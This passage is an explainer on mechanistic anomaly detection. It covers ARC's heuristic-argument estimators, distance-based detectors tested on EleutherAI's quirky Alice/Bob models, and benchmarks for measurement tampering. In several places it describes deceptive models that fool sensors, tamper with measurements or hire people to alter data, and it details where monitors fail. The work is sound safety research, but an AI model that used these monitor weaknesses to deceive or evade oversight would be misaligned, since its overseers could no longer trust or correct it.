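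Most successes so far are for random objects. By 2025, ARC had an algorithm that was competitive with sampling, in theory and in practice, at estimating how much of a space satisfies several random linear inequalities at once. It had extended the method to random logical formulas and the permanent of a random matrix. ARC's later overview reports an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights. The algorithm tracks cumulants from layer to layer and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. The overview gives no network sizes, error rates or running times, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage is. The accuracy is also an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off.

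These results show that a computer can beat sampling by following a network's calculation. They are much weaker evidence that it can find explanations, because a network with random weights has learned nothing that needs explaining. According to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying learned structure and giving it to an estimator, and continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

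The former ARC researcher who doubted anomaly detection wrote before most of this progress, and worried mainly that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like. ARC now has algorithms for estimation, but the criticism still applies to finding explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet and plans to make it the main focus of the next six months.

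### Facts outside the network

The same critic argues that many explanations can't come from the weights alone. Suppose the vault's AI system checks an online weather forecast and closes the flood gates when the forecast shows a storm. The diamond stays dry partly because the forecast is usually right. The network doesn't make the forecast accurate, and analysing the weights wouldn't show that it is. The explanation has to include an observed regularity about a website, which isn't a precise mathematical statement that a computer could check against the network.

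Safe distillation has the same difficulty when the trusted model consults websites or people, so the critic expects researchers would still have to rely on examples of normal behavior instead of an exact definition of an anomaly.

ARC's overview accepts that some facts have to come from observation, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, which no one could deduce from its weights. But the overview treats the model differently from the rest of the world. People can safely learn about the weather from samples because nothing has shaped it to fool them. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so they shouldn't assume that its behavior on new inputs will resemble what they have seen.

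In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. Researchers estimate the average from samples, then calculate the network's expected output from its weights. ARC says this is somewhat more accurate than running the network on the same samples. ARC has spent little time on more realistic distributions.

The distinction works well for weather, but less well for websites and people. A robber could edit the website where the vault's system reads the forecast, and a deceptive model could hire someone to do it. The website would be reliable in samples collected beforehand, so an explanation that treated its reliability as a fixed fact about the world would miss the attack, even if it described every step inside the network correctly.

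## Experiments on anomaly detection

Nobody can yet produce a heuristic argument that explains what a trained language model is doing, so most of the detectors that researchers have tested don't use explanations. They measure how far the model's activations on a new input are from its activations on trusted inputs.

### Measuring distance from normal

To build such a detector, researchers run the model on trusted inputs, record the activations at one layer and fit a distribution to them, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. The detector then scores each new input by how far its activations are from the distribution's center and flags the input if the score is too high. Researchers can also combine scores from several layers.

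A standard measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the list of their averages on the trusted inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of each activation's variance and each pair's covariance.

Suppose that in the vault's predictor, one activation, a, tracks whether the diamond is present, and another, b, tracks whether the footage shows a diamond. On the trusted plans, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9 because the cameras are right. The formula then becomes

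d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

If both activations are 2, the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1. If a is −2 and b is 2, because the footage shows a diamond that isn't there, the distance is about 8.9. The Mahalanobis distance separates the two points even though both are at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the center and each activation is within its usual range.

This distance stays the same if researchers rotate or stretch the axes, so they can use, for example, either x and y or x + y and x − y as variables. Replacing x and y with x² and y² can change the distance, however, so the detector still depends partly on the decomposition.

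It also misses some of the anomalies that worried Neyman. If three activations vary like the coin flips whose product is always 1, every combination of values is equally far from the center, including those whose product is −1.

Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by AUROC, as they do probes, but with anomalous and normal inputs in place of true and false statements. If two anomalous inputs score 9 and 4 and two normal ones score 5 and 2, the anomalous input has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one anomalous and one normal input, so the AUROC is 0.75.

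### Telling Bob from Alice

The quirky language models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob, give researchers a known anomaly to look for. EleutherAI, the research group that built them, initially got an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple detector. But every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing.

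Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names and come from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts use the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, and come from the hardest quarter. A good detector has to ignore the new names and harder questions, which are harmless novelty, and respond only to the switch to Bob's rule, which stands in for the harmful kind.

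They fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task separately. Besides plain activations, they tried several other features:

- *Attribution* features estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if researchers replaced part of its activations, for example with their average. This partly answers Neyman's objection that distance ignores what matters to the output.
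- *Probe shift* features estimate how much the same changes would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer.
- Sparse autoencoder latents come from a dictionary trained on Llama before the fine-tuning.
- A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network that reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution.

Some detectors used the *local outlier factor* instead of the Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted examples are around the new point with how crowded they are around its neighbors. For the sparse autoencoder, one scoring rule counted the active latents that had never been active on the trusted data.

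The *online* detectors learned only from trusted data, as they would have to if they were meant to catch the first anomaly. The *offline* ones also had the test inputs, without labels saying which were anomalous. The table gives the AUROC of the online detectors, averaged over all of them and for whichever did best on each task:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
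|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
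| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic on both models. On the other tasks, results were mixed for Mistral and close to chance for Llama. The "best" columns overstate practical performance, because researchers could pick the best detector for a task only after seeing which inputs were anomalous. The strongest offline detector, which also looked for directions in which the test data varied unusually, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

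Some of the low scores don't reflect a weakness in the detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat Bob differently on hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little to detect. Leaving out these three tasks raises the average for plain activations and Mahalanobis distance on Llama from 0.74 to 0.86. Nearly all the easy science questions also had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even the normal test inputs looked unlike the trusted data.

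But Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and sentiment, and the same detector scored only 0.49 and 0.54 on them. These are the most worrying results in the study, because the model had two ways of answering and its activations looked about equally normal for both. (The populations task had the same imbalance between "true" and "false" as the science questions, but detectors still did well on it with Mistral.)

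Mistral showed the reverse problem on modular addition, where it behaved almost the same for Alice and Bob but detectors told them apart very well. The detectors may have picked up that the model sorted the names into two groups, whether or not it then used a different rule for each.

The detectors also did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. With plain activations and Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, for example, the AUROC was 0.83 when they agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. This is encouraging, because mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to catch familiar outputs with unfamiliar causes. But the detectors may still have been responding to the names.

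The separation between the activations for Alice and Bob best predicted a detector's success. Johnston and colleagues measured it as the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. So the detectors work when the unusual inputs form a separate cluster.

A heuristic argument would instead have to follow the calculation that leads to the answer. So neither the failure on Llama's sentiment task nor the success on addition is evidence about whether ARC's proposal is right.

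Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 10,000 is anomalous. Among a million inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 50,000 false alarms. These error rates could be acceptable for discarding doubtful training examples, but not for guarding a vault.

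### Features that were meant to help

EleutherAI had hoped that attribution would improve on plain activations, because it measures what affects the answer. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently did. In these earlier experiments on Mistral, plain activations with the Mahalanobis distance had the best online average, 0.87. The best attribution method reached 0.85, and so did a combination of both kinds of feature. (The later paper gives 0.82 for plain activations with the same distance.)

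The averages hide attribution's one advantage, which was on sentence implication. It scored 0.93 there with the local outlier factor, while plain activations scored 0.57 with the Mahalanobis distance. Attribution therefore seems to capture something that distance between activations misses, but nobody found a way to use it without losing accuracy elsewhere.

Changing the variables made even less difference. In EleutherAI's second update, sparse autoencoder latents and the normalizing flow did about as well as plain activations on Llama, but no better. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99, across tasks and layers, between the scores of a sparse autoencoder detector and those of the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. If the latents were closer to the model's own ontology, we might expect them to separate the two ways of answering more cleanly. But the autoencoder came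 from the model before fine-tuning, so it may have lacked latents for what the model learned about Bob.

EleutherAI also looked for where the model switches between Alice and Bob by swapping activations between prompts that differed only in the name. On several tasks, a connection between two of Mistral's last layers appeared to play a large part in the switch. This method can't serve as a detector, because it requires known examples of the anomaly, but the results suggest that there is a mechanism to find.

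In a side experiment with image classifiers, a distance-based detector recognized images altered to fool an ordinary classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8. It did no better than chance when the classifier had been trained to resist such images. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI called its findings discouraging and gave MAD a lower priority.

### Benchmarks for tampering

The quirky models have no sensors. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets that do have something like them. Each case has a hidden fact and several measurements of it:

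| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a vault after a short program runs | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains "Diamond" |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
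| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three changes to it | Whether the rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference |
| Function correctness | Whether a function does what its description asks | Whether it passes each test |

The measurements are always right in the trusted cases, but in the rest they sometimes all look good even when the hidden fact is false. For instance, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock in a vault where someone has already faked the shine and description. Similarly, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

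The detector must separate these fakes from cases where everything looks good because it is good. Many of the good cases also differ from the trusted ones, so a detector that flagged everything new would fail.

Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, which gave it the role of the vault's predictor. The simplest ways to get a detector from it were to use its own confidence or to train on the trusted cases alone. They compared these baselines with four other methods:

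- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to separate cases whose measurements disagree from trusted cases. The hope is that it will also recognize tampering that fooled every measurement.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted from untrusted cases among those that look good, in the hope that fakes will seem stranger than honest novelties.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that shows whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on the trusted cases.
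- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves some untrusted cases out when it trains the model to predict whether all the measurements look good.

The ceiling was a probe trained on the true answers. On the diamond dataset, all four methods beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their summary that the methods also came close to the ceiling, but they report in their detailed results that none did.

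Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories but scored far below the ceiling. Some probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance. One difficulty is that the AI systems in these stories often earn money dishonestly, for example by hacking, which sounds like tampering even when the money is honestly reported. Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines, perhaps because the model could hardly predict the test results.

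The success of probing for evidence of tampering somewhat supports ARC's later idea that half-finished tampering makes the sensors disagree. Methods performed worst on the text properties and function correctness datasets, which contain no cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this could be a coincidence.

These datasets are also fixed, so nothing in them adapts to the detector. Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation, and EleutherAI likewise didn't test whether its detectors could withstand deliberate evasion. A detector's score on such data could therefore overstate how well it would do against a system trying to evade it.

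### Tests that ARC proposed

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post suggested three small worlds in which researchers would know exactly which mechanism was at work.

The first environment is a grid with walls, rocks that a robot can push, and a diamond on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model predicts the camera and plate readings from the robot's actions. The detector has to distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that push diamond-colored rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate.

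The second is the Game of Life problem with two sensors and a glider. An honest plan could be new here too, such as clearing debris from between the sensors before sending the glider.

In the third, a model turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture, and a second model detects squares near the center. Usually the detector responds because the bits specify a square, but sometimes four separate lines happen to form one. The task is to use the activations to tell these cases apart.

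None of the three groups, Johnston and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Roger and colleagues, used any of these three tests. The vault programs come closest to the grid, since they also have several sensors and a robber. The quirky models are closer to another of ARC's suggestions, which was to detect when an input has triggered a backdoor.

Backdoors and quirky models are flawed tests because researchers train the bad behavior into the model, which could leave traces that make the anomaly easier to detect. A scheming model might instead misbehave for the first time after deployment. Erik Jenner and his collaborators point out this weakness for backdoors.

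ARC also proposed testing detectors on mechanisms that ordinary language models already have. For example, a model might write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared or as excited. A detector given only the scared scenes as trusted data would have to flag the excited ones. Researchers would not have to train this difference into the model, but they would need another way to check which mechanism had produced each scream.
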